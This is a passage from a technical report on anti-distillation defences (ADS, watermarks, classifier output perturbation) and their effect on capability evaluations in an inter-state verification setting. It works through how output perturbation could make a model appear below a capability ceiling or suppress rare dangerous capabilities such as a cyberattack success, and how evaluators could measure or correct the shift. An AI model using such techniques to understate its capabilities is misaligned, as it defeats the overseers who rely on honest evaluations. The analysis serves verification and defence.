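Since $C_x$ is one such set, the shift cannot exceed the average of this distance over tasks. In the three-token example, ADS cut the first token's probability from 0.70 to 0.44. The distance is 0.26, and the score on a test that accepted only the first token would fall by 26 points.

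Pinsker's inequality links this distance to KL divergence. As stated in *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024), it is

$$d_{\text{TV}} \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}D_{\text{KL}}}$$

For the three tokens, the divergence of 0.16 nats gives a limit of 0.28, just above the true distance. The inequality still holds after averaging over tasks, so a fidelity budget of $\varepsilon$ nats per response limits the score shift to $\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$. A budget of 0.02 nats allows a shift of up to 10 points. Because the limit depends on the square root of the budget, A would have to cut the budget a hundredfold, to 0.0002 nats, to guarantee a shift of no more than 1 point.

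A perturbation can come very close to this limit. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SimpleMark*, work out the cheapest way to push a model towards a chosen set of outputs, in their case to hide a message in its text. The method multiplies every probability inside the set by one factor and every probability outside it by another. Applied to the set of correct responses, it moves a score from $s$ to $s'$ at a cost of

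$$\mathrm{kl}(s'\,\|\,s) = s'\log\frac{s'}{s}+(1-s')\log\frac{1-s'}{1-s}$$

No perturbation can reach $s'$ with less divergence. Moving a score from 50% to 40% costs 0.0201 nats, almost exactly what Pinsker's inequality implies. Solving the formula for other clean scores gives the full range that a budget of 0.02 nats allows:

| Clean score | Lowest perturbed score | Highest perturbed score |
|---|---|---|
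| 72% | 62.8% | 80.7% |
| 50% | 40.0% | 60.0% |
| 10% | 4.6% | 16.5% |
| 2% | below 0.01% | 5.4% |

The first of these models could therefore appear to be well under a 70% ceiling. The original model might still have written each transcript, and only the proportions of right and wrong answers would have changed.

### Small changes add up over a long response

By the chain rule, divergence adds up from token to token. Suppose that each token contributes 0.001 nats, enough to raise the probability of one of two equally likely words from 50% to about 52%. Over 500 tokens the total is 0.5 nats, for which Pinsker's inequality allows a shift of 50 points. The exact formula allows a model with a clean score of 50% to fall to about 5%.

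At a KL divergence of 2 nats, Pinsker's limit reaches 100 points, so it no longer restricts how far a score can move. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, $d_{\text{TV}} \le \sqrt{1-e^{-D_{\text{KL}}}}$, gives a limit below 100 points at any finite divergence, but at 2 nats it still allows a change of 93 points. A reasoning trace of 2,000 tokens would reach 2 nats at 0.001 nats per token.

These are worst cases, which would require the changes at all 500 positions to work together to turn right answers into wrong ones. Most changes of wording make no difference to whether an answer is correct. Kim and colleagues let their method move up to 5% of the probability at each token, although a second limit held it below that at about nine tokens in ten. Over a long response, a 5% limit per token is far too loose to guarantee anything about the score. Yet their test model solved 278 of 300 grade-school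 mathematics problems with a short hidden message and 272 without one. On 198 graduate-level science questions, it got 112 right with the short message, 103 with a longer one and 110 with none. The model answered each question only once, so differences of this size could easily be chance.

Kim and colleagues' method favours tokens chosen by a secret key that is unrelated to whether an answer is right. The ADS penalty, by contrast, targets the ability that the test measures, so ADS is likely to shift the score more than a watermark with the same divergence would, though still by much less than the worst case. A state that wanted a low score could aim for the worst case directly.

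### Rare capabilities

An agreement on dangerous capabilities may depend on tasks that a model completes only occasionally. Suppose that A's model completes a certain cyberattack in 2% of attempts. A could run a program that checks each response, discards any success and draws again. This would reduce the released success rate to zero and raise the probability of every other response by a factor of 1/0.98. The divergence is $-\ln(0.98) \approx 0.020$ nats, and the program would need only about 2% more responses. A divergence budget that limits the shift in an ordinary score to 10 points therefore lets A hide this capability completely.

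Halving the success rate to 1% requires even less divergence, about 0.003 nats. Pinsker's inequality then allows a fall of 3.9 points, which is useless as a limit because the clean score is only 2%. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) covers a refined version that is much tighter for small probabilities. It limits a fall from a clean score $s$ to $\sqrt{2s\varepsilon}$, or 1.1 points here, which is close to the actual fall of 1 point but still more than half of the clean score.

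A fall of one percentage point can matter because an attacker can usually try again and needs to succeed only once. If the success rate falls from 2% to 1%, the chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts falls from about 64% to about 39%. An evaluator would also struggle to tell the two rates apart, since 100 attempts produce no successes 13% of the time at a 2% rate and 37% of the time at a 1% rate.

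A defence used in good faith might also suppress rare capabilities. PoE suppresses whatever the teacher is much more likely to write than the proxy, which would include a rare skill that the proxy lacks. Suppose that the teacher succeeds 2% of the time and the proxy 0.02%. If the two models differ only in how often they succeed, PoE with equal weights, applied to whole responses, would succeed about 0.2% of the time. This is a tenfold reduction, with a KL divergence from the teacher of only 0.014 nats. In practice, PoE works token by token, so the real effect could be larger or smaller.

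### Undoing the shift with probability ratios

B could correct the score if it knew how much the perturbation had changed the probability of each response. The technique is importance sampling, which estimates an average under one distribution from samples of another. It multiplies each mark by the ratio of clean to perturbed probability:

$$\hat{s} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[y_i\in C_{x_i}]\,w(y_i) \qquad\qquad w(y_i)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{rel}}(y_i\mid x_i)}$$

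Here $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise. A correct response that the perturbation made half as likely counts double. The sampling program already computes both probabilities for each token, so recording the ratio adds almost no overhead. The estimate is right on average as long as the perturbed model can still produce every correct response that the clean model can.

The ratio for a response is the product of the ratios for its tokens. In the three-token example, the token ratios are 1.60, 0.59 and 0.36. A response made up of 100 such choices typically has a ratio of around one ten-millionth. Almost every response therefore contributes almost nothing to the average, which depends mostly on a few extremely rare ones.

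Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues (2015), in *Importance Sampling*, measure the cost of the technique by its second moment, the average of $w^2$ over the perturbed outputs. Dividing the number of responses by this figure gives roughly the number of clean responses they are worth. For the three tokens it is

$$\frac{0.70^2}{0.44}+\frac{0.25^2}{0.42}+\frac{0.05^2}{0.14}\approx 1.29$$

when computed from the unrounded probabilities. Over 100 tokens this compounds to about $10^{11}$.

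That figure is too pessimistic. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that the number of samples needed is roughly the exponential of the KL divergence of the clean distribution from the perturbed one. The second moment can be far larger because most of it comes from ratios so rare that an accurate estimate doesn't need them. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) gives an example in which the second moment is infinite but the divergence is finite. In the three-token example, the divergence in this direction is 0.147 nats per token, so 100 tokens would require about 2.5 million responses. 500 tokens would require about $10^{32}$, so the technique still fails on long text.

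With too few responses, the corrected score will usually be too low, because the sample misses the rare responses with very large ratios. Under a capability ceiling, that error favours A. B can check for this by averaging the ratios themselves, which should give 1. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that this average usually falls well short of 1 when the sample is much too small. They also analyse a common variant that divides by the sum of the ratios, which removes this warning sign. They construct a case in which the variant almost always returns 100% for an event that may be rare.

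Importance sampling works when the perturbation is weak. If many small changes add up to 0.5 nats per response, the second moment of the importance weights is only about 2.7. A test on the perturbed outputs would be about as precise as one on clean outputs if it were less than three times as large, even though the changes could have moved the uncorrected score by 45 points.

Measuring rare capabilities takes larger samples. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that the sample size needed to estimate a small probability to within a reasonable fraction of its value depends on the divergence between the clean model's successes and the perturbed outputs. If a perturbation cuts a 2% success rate to 0.1% without changing the distribution of successful responses, B needs on the order of 1,000 responses instead of 50. If it removes the successes altogether, B has none to reweight.

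The ratios would also help B copy the model. By weighting each training example by $w$, B would cancel the perturbation exactly, without having to guess A's proxy or loss. So A could reasonably insist that the ratios stay inside the enclave.

### Measuring the shift with paired answers

A more practical correction is to measure the shift. The model answers each of $n$ tasks twice, once with clean sampling and once with the perturbation, and the same grader marks both answers. The average difference in marks, $\hat\delta$, estimates the score shift. Its standard error is

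$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat\delta)=\sqrt{\frac{d-\delta^2}{n}}$$

where $\delta$ is the true shift and $d$ is the share of discordant tasks, those on which one answer passes and the other fails. Suppose that 10% of tasks pass only with clean sampling and 5% pass only with the perturbation. The shift is then −5 points and $d$ is 0.15. A standard error of 2.5 points requires (0.15 − 0.0025) / 0.025² = 236 pairs, or about 240. The 95% confidence interval would run from roughly −10 to 0, so B would know that the shift was probably negative but not much about its size. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take about 1,475 pairs.

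Pairing removes the noise caused by differences in task difficulty. If B compared a clean score of 72% with a perturbed score of 67% on a different set of tasks, it would need about 680 tasks in each set to get the same standard error of 2.5 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends question-by-question comparison for this reason.

Some discordance would occur even without perturbation. A model that passes a task half the time will give one right and one wrong answer in half of all pairs. Averaging several answers with the perturbation and several without it reduces this noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) puts the standard error of a paired comparison on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, at about 4 points without averaging and 1 to 2 points with it.

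The clean half of a calibration run gives an unbiased score for its own tasks, so the estimated shift is useful mainly for other tasks, such as those whose transcripts B's staff need to read. Suppose B gets a perturbed score of 67% on 500 such tasks and adds back the estimated shift of 5 points. The standard errors are 2.1 points for the score and 2.5 for the correction, so the corrected score is 72% with a standard error of 3.3 points. This is too imprecise to settle whether the model is above a ceiling of 70%.

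The correction also assumes that the shift is the same on both sets of tasks. A could defeat the correction by using a weaker perturbation during calibration, so B would need attestation that the proxy, the loss and the perturbation strength had not changed. Even then, a shift measured on easy tasks might not apply to hard ones. Measuring rare capabilities again takes many more pairs. To measure a fall from 2% to 1% with a standard error of half a percentage point, B would need about 1,180 pairs of independently drawn answers.

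### Can outputs harm a student without drifting?

None of these corrections would be necessary if A could harm a student without changing the distribution of its model's outputs, but strictly speaking this is impossible. Training is a computation on data, so if the whole set of released responses has the same joint distribution as a clean set, the students trained on it will have the same distribution of abilities.

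Some watermarks appear to come close. A watermark is a hidden statistical signal that lets a model's owner recognise its text later. Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*, replace the random numbers used in sampling with a secret sequence, the key. One of their methods, applied to the three tokens, lays the probabilities end to end, so that the first token covers 0 to 0.70, the second 0.70 to 0.95 and the third the rest. If the next number in the key is 0.80, the model writes the second token. They call the method distortion-free because each token appears exactly as often as it should when averaged over all possible keys, although the choice is fixed for any one key.

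A student trains on text generated with the owner's key, not on an average over all keys. Kim and colleagues sampled the next token 10,000 times for each of 10 prompts, with and without a watermark. For ArcMark and BiMark, two schemes designed to preserve the distribution on average over keys, they estimated total variation distances of 0.46 to 0.65 between the watermarked and unwatermarked distributions. They also proved that a watermark that leaves the distribution exactly unchanged for every key cannot carry even one bit of information.

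*Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between watermarks that preserve the distribution of one token, of one complete response, and of many responses together. It proves that no watermark can preserve the distribution of many responses together once keys repeat. Keys must eventually repeat, because a detector that checked text against unlimited keys would find a chance match in any text. Under two of the common schemes, repeating a key on the same prompt always gives the same first token. An evaluator who drew 50 answers to one prompt with repeated keys could therefore get far fewer than 50 independent attempts.

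*On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) found that student models trained on watermarked text learned even low-distortion watermarks, though they learned these less strongly and needed more data. But learning a watermark does not make a student less capable. A could try many keys and use the one whose text most harmed a proxy model, but the guarantee about the average over random keys would then no longer apply to the text B received. Kuditipudi and colleagues say that watermarks meant to influence models trained on the marked text are not distortion-free "by design".

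*SoK* (2024), a survey of watermarking, calls a scheme undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish the watermarked outputs from the original model's, however many queries it makes. Such a scheme must preserve every quality measure that a computer can evaluate efficiently, including any automatically graded test score, because otherwise the measure itself would reveal the watermark. By the same reasoning, an undetectable alteration cannot stop a distiller, since training a student and testing it is also an efficient procedure. If the altered outputs produced measurably worse students, a distiller who could also train on clean outputs would detect the alteration by comparing the two students.

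*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by preserving the distribution for each account but not across accounts. The method groups prompts by meaning and derives the random seed from the group and the number of times the account has already asked about it. Each account receives independent responses with exactly the original probabilities. A distiller who spreads similar prompts over many accounts receives responses generated from the same seeds, so they have much less variety than the same number of independent responses. In the simplest version, which ignores prompts, 50 accounts provide no more information than one.

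In the experiments, each training prompt had ten versions with the same meaning, and versions in the same group shared a seed 70% of the time, which linked their responses. A Llama student scored 73.4% on grade-school mathematics after training on independently sampled responses and 62.7% after training on the linked ones, up from 43.6% before training. On programming, a Qwen student scored 72.0% and 65.2% respectively, up from 56.7%. The method removed about a third to a half of the students' gains on these two tests without changing the probability of any individual response.

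This offers little protection against a state that tests a model through one channel, because the state is then equivalent to a single account. If the state used many accounts, its average score would still be unbiased, but its attempts would no longer be independent. In the extreme case, 50 accounts sending the same prompt would all receive the same response, so the chance of seeing a capability that appears in 2% of responses at least once would be 2% instead of 64%. Diao and colleagues recommend that providers give large-scale evaluators separate access without linked seeds.

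## Experiments on image classifiers

Researchers tried output perturbation on image classifiers before trying it on today's language models. A classifier sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes and returns a probability for each class. Between 2018 and about 2024, successive groups proposed ways to alter those probabilities, and other groups found ways around most of them. ADS takes its central idea from this work.

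### Copying a classifier

The distiller collects unlabelled pictures, sends them to the teacher, and trains a student to reproduce the probabilities the teacher returns. This literature calls the practice model stealing. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Prediction Poisoning*, ran four such attacks on six undefended teachers, with 50,000 queries each. In the strongest attack, the distiller drew pictures from a large public collection. The student scored 99.1% on handwritten digits, against the teacher's 99.4%, and 65.1% on 200 species of bird, against the teacher's 80.4%. Lee, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations*, put the price of commercial image services at about 1 to 10 dollars per 1,000 queries, so 50,000 queries would have cost 50 to 500 dollars.

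A student can copy its teacher from far fewer samples when it sees how the teacher ranks the classes it rejects. In a test on handwritten digits, Lee and colleagues found that a student trained on the teacher's probabilities agreed with the teacher 97% of the time after 300 samples. A student trained only on the most likely class for each picture needed 19,200 samples to reach 96%.

### Hiding the ranking

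The defence that Lee and colleagues proposed tries to keep the top label and scramble the rest. They add a final layer to the classifier, called a reverse sigmoid, which replaces each probability $y_k$ with

$$\tilde y_k = \frac{1}{Z}\left(y_k - b\left[\sigma\big(c\,\sigma^{-1}(y_k)\big)-\tfrac{1}{2}\right]\right)$$

$\sigma$ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\sigma^{-1}$ is its inverse. $Z$ makes the results sum to one, $b$ sets the size of the change and $c$ its shape. The bracket is positive for probabilities above one half and negative for those below, so the layer lowers high probabilities and raises low ones, the lowest most. With $b = 0.7$ and $c = 0.2$, probabilities of 0.90, 0.0999 and 0.0001 become about 0.66, 0.14 and 0.20. The top label stays the same, but a class to which the teacher gave almost no probability now comes second.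 A distiller cannot simply invert the formula, because two different original probabilities can produce the same released one.

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, a student trained on the altered outputs scored only 36%, while the teacher's accuracy fell from 75% to 73%. The alteration changed the teacher's top label on 15% of the pictures, but accuracy fell only slightly because most of these changes either offset one another or swapped one wrong answer for another.

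### Turning the student's gradient

Orekondy and colleagues aimed to damage the student's training directly. A student that trains on the probabilities $y$ moves its weights in the direction

$$u(y)=\sum_k y_k\,\nabla\log p_k(x;\theta_P)$$

where $p_k(x;\theta_P)$ is the probability that the proxy student gives to class $k$ for the picture $x$. Prediction poisoning picks the released probabilities $\tilde y$ that turn this direction as far as possible from the true one, within a distance limit $r$:

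$$\max_{\tilde y}\ 2\big(1-\cos\angle(u(\tilde y),u(y))\big)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_k|\tilde y_k-y_k|\le r$$

The distance is twice the total variation distance, so it runs from 0 to 2. To find a good $\tilde y$, the defender tries putting all the probability on each class in turn. It keeps the class that turns the gradient furthest and mixes it into the teacher's real answer until the distance reaches $r$. Orekondy and colleagues got their best results with an untrained proxy with random weights.

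The defence cut the student's score on handwritten digits from 99.1% to 69.8% and lowered the teacher's accuracy by less than one point. On bird images, it cut the student's score from 65.1% to 41.9% and lowered the teacher's accuracy by 2 points.

The gradient turned less than these results might suggest. Orekondy and colleagues measured the angle on CIFAR-10 in a test where the defender knew the student's exact weights. With $r$ at about 1, half the maximum, the average turn was 25 degrees. A small step 25 degrees away from the true gradient direction still makes about 91% as much progress as a step along it, so the student kept learning, only more slowly. The average turn passed 90 degrees only at $r = 2$, where the released probabilities can be completely unrelated to the original ones.

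### Answering unusual queries wrongly

Prediction poisoning perturbs every answer, including those that go to honest users. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, observed that a distiller usually lacks pictures like the teacher's own training data and has to send something else. Teachers tend to be less sure of such pictures. Their method therefore looks at the teacher's highest probability, $y_{\max}$, and releases

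$$\tilde y=(1-a)\,y+a\,m\qquad\qquad a=\frac{1}{1+e^{1000\,(y_{\max}-t)}}$$

where $m$ is the output of a second model trained to give wrong answers and $t$ is a threshold. The factor of 1,000 makes $a$ work almost like a switch. If $t$ is 0.50, a picture with a top probability of 0.51 gets the true answer and one with 0.49 gets the false one.

On a test with 17 kinds of flower, a student scored 14.3% under this defence and 63.6% under prediction poisoning. At the settings compared, both defences lowered the teacher's accuracy from 98.2% to about 91%. Kariyappa and Qureshi also report that their defence can cut a student's accuracy by up to 40% while lowering the teacher's by less than half a point.

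This would be a bad defence to allow in a verification evaluation. State B writes its own tasks, and some may be unlike anything in A's training data, or hard enough that A's model has low confidence in its answers. The defence would make the model answer those tasks wrongly. The score would fall most on the new and difficult tasks, which are likely to matter most in an agreement about dangerous capabilities.

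### Training a teacher that cannot teach

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Undistillable*, altered the teacher's weights instead of its outputs. They start with an ordinary classifier, whose weights are $\theta_0$, and train a "nasty teacher" with weights $\theta_T$ to minimise

$$-\log y_c(\theta_T)\;-\;\omega\tau^2\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(y^{\tau}(\theta_T)\,\|\,y^{\tau}(\theta_0)\big)$$

averaged over the training pictures. The first term rewards a high probability for the correct class, $c$. The second rewards being as different as possible from the ordinary classifier, with both sets of probabilities softened by a temperature $\tau$, and $\omega$ sets the balance. The resulting model usually picks the right class but also gives high probabilities to a few unrelated ones.

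On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, a nasty teacher scored 77.42%, almost the same as the ordinary teacher's 77.44%. A small student, MobileNetV2, scored 73.11% after learning from the ordinary teacher and 3.45% after learning from the nasty one. A larger student, ResNet-18, fell only from 79.03% to 74.81%. The effect differs so much between these students that a defender can hardly predict it without knowing which student the distiller will train.

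The drop to 3.45% also overstates the protection, because these students had the correct labels for their training pictures. MobileNetV2 scored 69.12% when it trained on the labels alone, so a distiller who noticed the failure could ignore the teacher and lose only the 4 points that a normal teacher would have added.

### Steering the student towards a chosen direction

Mazeika, Li and Forsyth (2022), in *How to Steer Your Adversary*, returned to the gradient and made the problem easier to solve. Their method, gradient redirection, pushes the student's weights in a direction $z$ that the defender chooses:

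$$\max_{\tilde y}\ \langle u(\tilde y),z\rangle=\max_{\tilde y}\ \sum_k\tilde y_k v_k\qquad\qquad v_k=\big\langle\nabla\log p_k(x;\theta_P),\,z\big\rangle$$

with the same distance limit as before. Each class now has a fixed value, $v_k$, much as each token has a penalty in ADS. The best solution takes $r/2$ of probability from the classes with the lowest values and gives it to the class with the highest. If the original probabilities are 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, the values are −1, +1 and +2, and $r$ is 0.4, the defender moves 0.20 from the first class to the third and releases 0.50, 0.20 and 0.30. Mazeika and colleagues prove that this greedy procedure is optimal. They also compute all the values together, at roughly the cost of three extra forward passes, where prediction poisoning needs a separate gradient for every class.

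They use the same $z$ for every image, so the perturbations add up during training instead of cancelling out. They also train the proxy on the distiller's queries. Khaled, Dhaouadi and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks*, object that this assumes the queries arrive in a large batch and the system serving the model has the hardware to train on them.

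Mazeika and colleagues compared the defences on CIFAR-10 against a distiller who had pictures of the right kinds of object. They measured the harm to honest users by the teacher's loss of accuracy and by the distance between the released and original probabilities.

| Defence | Student's error when the teacher loses 1 point of accuracy | Student's error at an average distance of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
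| None | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| Random noise | 9.8% | 9.3% |
| Reverse sigmoid | excluded, because the distance was above 1 | 9.3% |
| Adaptive misinformation | 10.4% | 12.1% |
| Prediction poisoning | 12.6% | 9.5% |
| Gradient redirection | 16.4% | 15.5% |

Prediction poisoning does better than adaptive misinformation on one measure and worse on the other. Gradient redirection does best on both, but a student with 16.4% error still has 83.6% accuracy, compared with about 93% for the defended teacher. With suitable images, a passive distiller could copy most of the teacher's ability.

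### Ignoring everything but the top label

The simplest countermeasure is to ignore the probabilities and train only on the top label. Lee and colleagues tested this against their own defence on CIFAR-10. The student agreed with the original teacher on 78% of pictures, compared with 40% when it trained on the altered probabilities. Reaching 78% took 19,200 queries, while a student trained on unaltered probabilities needed 4,800. Having to make four times as many queries might not deter a commercial rival. It could matter more between states, because an agreement can limit how many tasks one of them may run.

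Orekondy and colleagues found that a variant of prediction poisoning that always preserves the top label gave almost no protection against this attack. The full version, which sometimes changes the top label, still lowered the student's accuracy by 9 points. The remaining protection therefore came from giving some wrong answers, which also lower the teacher's own score.

Later attackers needed progressively less to copy a model. Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu (2022), in *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, copied a CIFAR-10 classifier using only its top labels and no real photographs. They trained an image generator on random triangles, rectangles and ellipses, and improved it alongside the student. With about 8 million queries, the student scored 84.5%, compared with the teacher's 95.6%. When they started from photographs of unrelated objects instead, the student scored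 92.1%. No plausible evaluation would allow 8 million queries, but the result makes it unlikely that altering outputs while preserving the top label can protect a model on an open service.

### Erasing parts of the picture

A distiller that receives only the teacher's top label can also recover some of the class ranking. In *Black-Box Dissector*, Wang and colleagues (2021) do this by covering part of an image and querying the teacher again. The distiller uses its current student to estimate which region led to the first label, then fills a rectangle there with random values. If the label changes, the distiller has learned the teacher's second-ranked class. In one example, a bird classifier's top two classes for a photograph were Anna's hummingbird and the common yellowthroat, and each depended on a different region.

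Another component of the attack needs no queries. The distiller makes several copies of a picture with random patches covered, averages the student's own predictions for them, and uses the average as an additional training target. This keeps the student from memorising the wrong labels that a defence introduces. The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10 after 30,000 queries, with each defence at the strongest setting that Wang and colleagues tried.

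| Defence | Teacher | Ordinary attack | Black-Box Dissector | Black-Box Dissector without averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.56% | 74.44% | 80.47% | 79.02% |
| Adaptive misinformation | 85.14% | 54.98% | 74.40% | 61.81% |
| Prediction poisoning | 89.45% | 58.01% | 79.23% | 76.49% |

Adaptive misinformation and prediction poisoning both look strong against the ordinary attack, where they lowered the student's accuracy by 16 to 19 points. Against Black-Box Dissector, adaptive misinformation lowered the student's accuracy by 6.1 points and the teacher's by 6.4, while prediction poisoning lowered the student's by 1.2 and the teacher's by 2.1. Against this attack, each defence would therefore have lowered the teacher's score in an evaluation by more than it lowered the student's accuracy.

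### Reversing the perturbation

Early attempts to undo the perturbation mostly failed. Lee and colleagues gave a distiller 16,670 pairs of original and altered outputs, far more help than a real distiller would get, and trained a small network to reconstruct the originals from the altered ones. The network recovered some of the lost information, but the resulting student agreed with the teacher on only 22% of images.

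*QUEEN* (2024) describes an attack called D-DAE, which first identifies the teacher's defence and then uses the distiller's own "shadow" models to generate clean outputs. It also describes partial Bayes, an attack that samples around each query to estimate the original answer. *Neural Honeytrace* (2025) describes a simpler attack, which averages the teacher's answers over several modified versions of the same picture. Averaging does not always help; Orekondy and colleagues found that repeated queries with cropping and flipping worked less well against prediction poisoning than training on the top label.

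Nasty teachers proved easier to undo. In *Distilling the Undistillable*, Jandial, Khasbage and colleagues (2022) noticed that the false peaks in the outputs obscure the smaller probabilities, which still hold useful information. They raised the temperature to 50 or more, which flattens the peaks, and mixed the result with the correct label. In a second method, they trained a chain of new models, each to differ from the one before, and averaged their outputs, which were close to those of an ordinary teacher. They report gains of up to 68.63% for students, about as large as the worst collapse Ma and colleagues had produced. Both methods need labelled images, which a distiller may not have.

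### The same perturbation under different metrics

When a classifier's outputs are perturbed, the validity of an evaluation depends on what it measures. Suppose the teacher assigns three classes probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and the defender releases 0.50, 0.05 and 0.45. The first class still has the highest probability, so top-label accuracy is unchanged.

Log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, does change. If the first class is correct, log loss rises from 0.36 to 0.69. If the original probabilities are accurate, so that the first class is correct for 70% of such pictures, the second for 20% and the third for 10%, the average log loss rises from 0.80 to 1.16. The share of pictures whose correct class is among the top two falls from 90% to 80%, because the second and third classes have changed places. Top-label accuracy stays at 70%.

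Users may need the confidence scores that the perturbation changes. Khaled and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that acts only when its vision system's confidence passes a threshold. If the threshold were 0.6, this perturbation would stop the car from acting on a correct label. An evaluator measuring how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy would also get a wrong result.

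If A and B cared only about top-label accuracy, A could alter the other probabilities as much as it liked without shifting the score. But then B would not need to see them, and the enclave could withhold them.

### Why text has no spare part

Most tests score a classifier on its top label, while the remaining probabilities mainly help a student model learn from it. The output of a language model that releases only text can't be divided this way, because the sampled words are both the answer and the training data. A distiller who trains on that text is already learning from labels alone, as attackers of classifiers fell back on doing, with each token serving as a label.

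If the program always picked the most likely token, a defence that preserved the top choice would therefore not hinder this distiller, because the student would be trained on identical text. To make the text worse as training data, the defender has to change some of the words, and a grader scores those same words.

Altering a classifier's probabilities changes what the user receives but has no further effect on the model, whereas an altered word in a language model's text can influence every word after it.

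Even on a test that grades only final answers, a defender who alters the reasoning trace can make the answer wrong, because the model works out its answer from the trace. This can happen even if the perturbation stops just before the answer. The altered trace is also a poor basis for an audit, even if the answer is unaffected.

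## Experiments with distillers who train on outputs as received

Researchers who test these defences on language models have to measure both how much a student model learns from the altered outputs and how well those outputs still answer the questions. Most have tested their methods against a passive distiller, who queries each prompt once and trains on the outputs as received.

### The common design

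Most later experiments follow the pattern set by Savani and colleagues. Their teacher was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek made by distilling R1. The proxy student was Qwen2.5-3B, and the real student was Llama-3.2-3B, which is about the same size as the proxy but comes from a different company. The teacher generated traces for a set of training problems, and the student trained on those traces. The researchers then tested both teacher and student on GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH (competition problems) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects).

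To score each trace, a program adds the words "Final Answer" and an opening bracket to the end, and the model writes up to 32 more tokens. A teacher whose trace has broken down or run out of space can still be marked correct this way, so its accuracy may be higher than on a test where it had to finish unaided.

Any defender can spoil a student's training data by making the teacher worse, most easily by raising the sampling temperature. Savani and colleagues therefore used high-temperature sampling as their baseline and compared students at equal teacher accuracy. A defence is useful only if it harms the student more than random noise that lowers the teacher's accuracy by the same amount.

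### ADS against random noise

On MMLU, the teacher scored 72%, and a student trained on its ordinary outputs scored up to 52%. When Savani and colleagues raised the temperature until the teacher lost 4 points, the student still scored about 52%. When they used ADS and the teacher lost the same 4 points, the student's score fell to as low as 40%.

On GSM8K, ADS lowered the student's accuracy from 65% to 56%, while the teacher's fell only from 90% to 89%. At a higher perturbation strength, the student scored lower than it had without any distillation, and the teacher still solved 70% of the problems. High-temperature sampling pushed the student below that baseline only after the teacher's accuracy had dropped to 20%. Random errors probably do little harm because they differ from trace to trace and largely cancel out during training.

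Savani and colleagues also ran a stricter control. They shuffled ADS's penalties among the tokens and flipped some of their signs, which kept the size of the perturbation but destroyed the information in it. They call this a strong baseline, but conclude from the comparison that the original penalties carry useful information about what harms a student.

The defence transferred between model families, from a Qwen proxy to a Llama student. Results on GSM8K were broadly similar when all three models came from the same family, whether Qwen or Llama.

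Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) later found weaker effects when they ran ADS on the same teacher and student. Their paper, *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, also tests their own method, CALA, which the next part explains. The table gives their GSM8K results, averaged over three runs. The student scored 43.5% without distillation.

| Outputs the student trained on | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
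|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.9 | 89.4% | 57.5% |
| Temperature 1.5 | 59.8% | 56.1% |
| ADS, weakest setting | 89.2% | 60.5% |
| ADS, second setting | 84.5% | 56.3% |
| ADS, third setting | 79.1% | 50.8% |
| ADS, strongest setting | 66.3% | 40.4% |
| CALA, weakest setting | 89.4% | 56.1% |
| CALA, second setting | 83.0% | 52.2% |
| CALA, third setting | 79.9% | 47.7% |
| CALA, strongest setting | 68.2% | 39.2% |

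At its weakest setting, ADS gave no protection. It had a clear effect only once the teacher had lost about 10 points, and by then the student had lost about 7. The student still scored 7 points higher than it would have without the teacher's outputs. On MMLU, Dao and colleagues measured student accuracy of 49.4% when the ADS teacher scored 68.0%. Savani and colleagues had reported student accuracy of 40% at roughly the same teacher accuracy. The two groups used different temperatures and training schedules, which may account for some of the gap. The gap suggests that the protection depends on training details that a defender doesn't control.

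If state A used ADS while state B tested A's model, these figures would be discouraging for both. The test score would shift by 10 points, and A would have removed only about half of what B's student model could learn.

### Building the perturbation into the model

ADS has to run a proxy for every token. Defensive Output Generation (DOGe), from 2025, avoids this by training the teacher in advance. It changes only the teacher's output layer, the final set of weights, which turns the model's internal state into a score for each token. Hartman and colleagues write its aim as

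$$\max_{\theta_T}\ \big[\mathrm{Perf}(\theta_T)-c\,\mathrm{Perf}(\theta_S^{*})\big]$$

where $\mathrm{Perf}$ is performance on a task, $\theta_S^{*}$ is the student that results from training on the teacher's outputs, and $c$ sets the balance. Training a new student after every small change to the teacher would take far too long. According to Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, DOGe instead pushes the teacher's probabilities away from a proxy student's, as measured by KL divergence, while preserving its performance on the task. (This is a different group from the Ma and colleagues who trained nasty teachers.)

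Dao and colleagues reproduced DOGe with its official code. In some runs, the teacher collapsed to about 31% on GSM8K. In the usable runs, the teacher scored between 82.9% and 86.9%, and the student between 55.0% and 57.0%. The student was at most 2.5 points below one trained on outputs sampled at a temperature of 0.9, so DOGe gave almost no protection here. Dao and colleagues were comparing DOGe with a method of their own, and DOGe's developers might have tuned it better.

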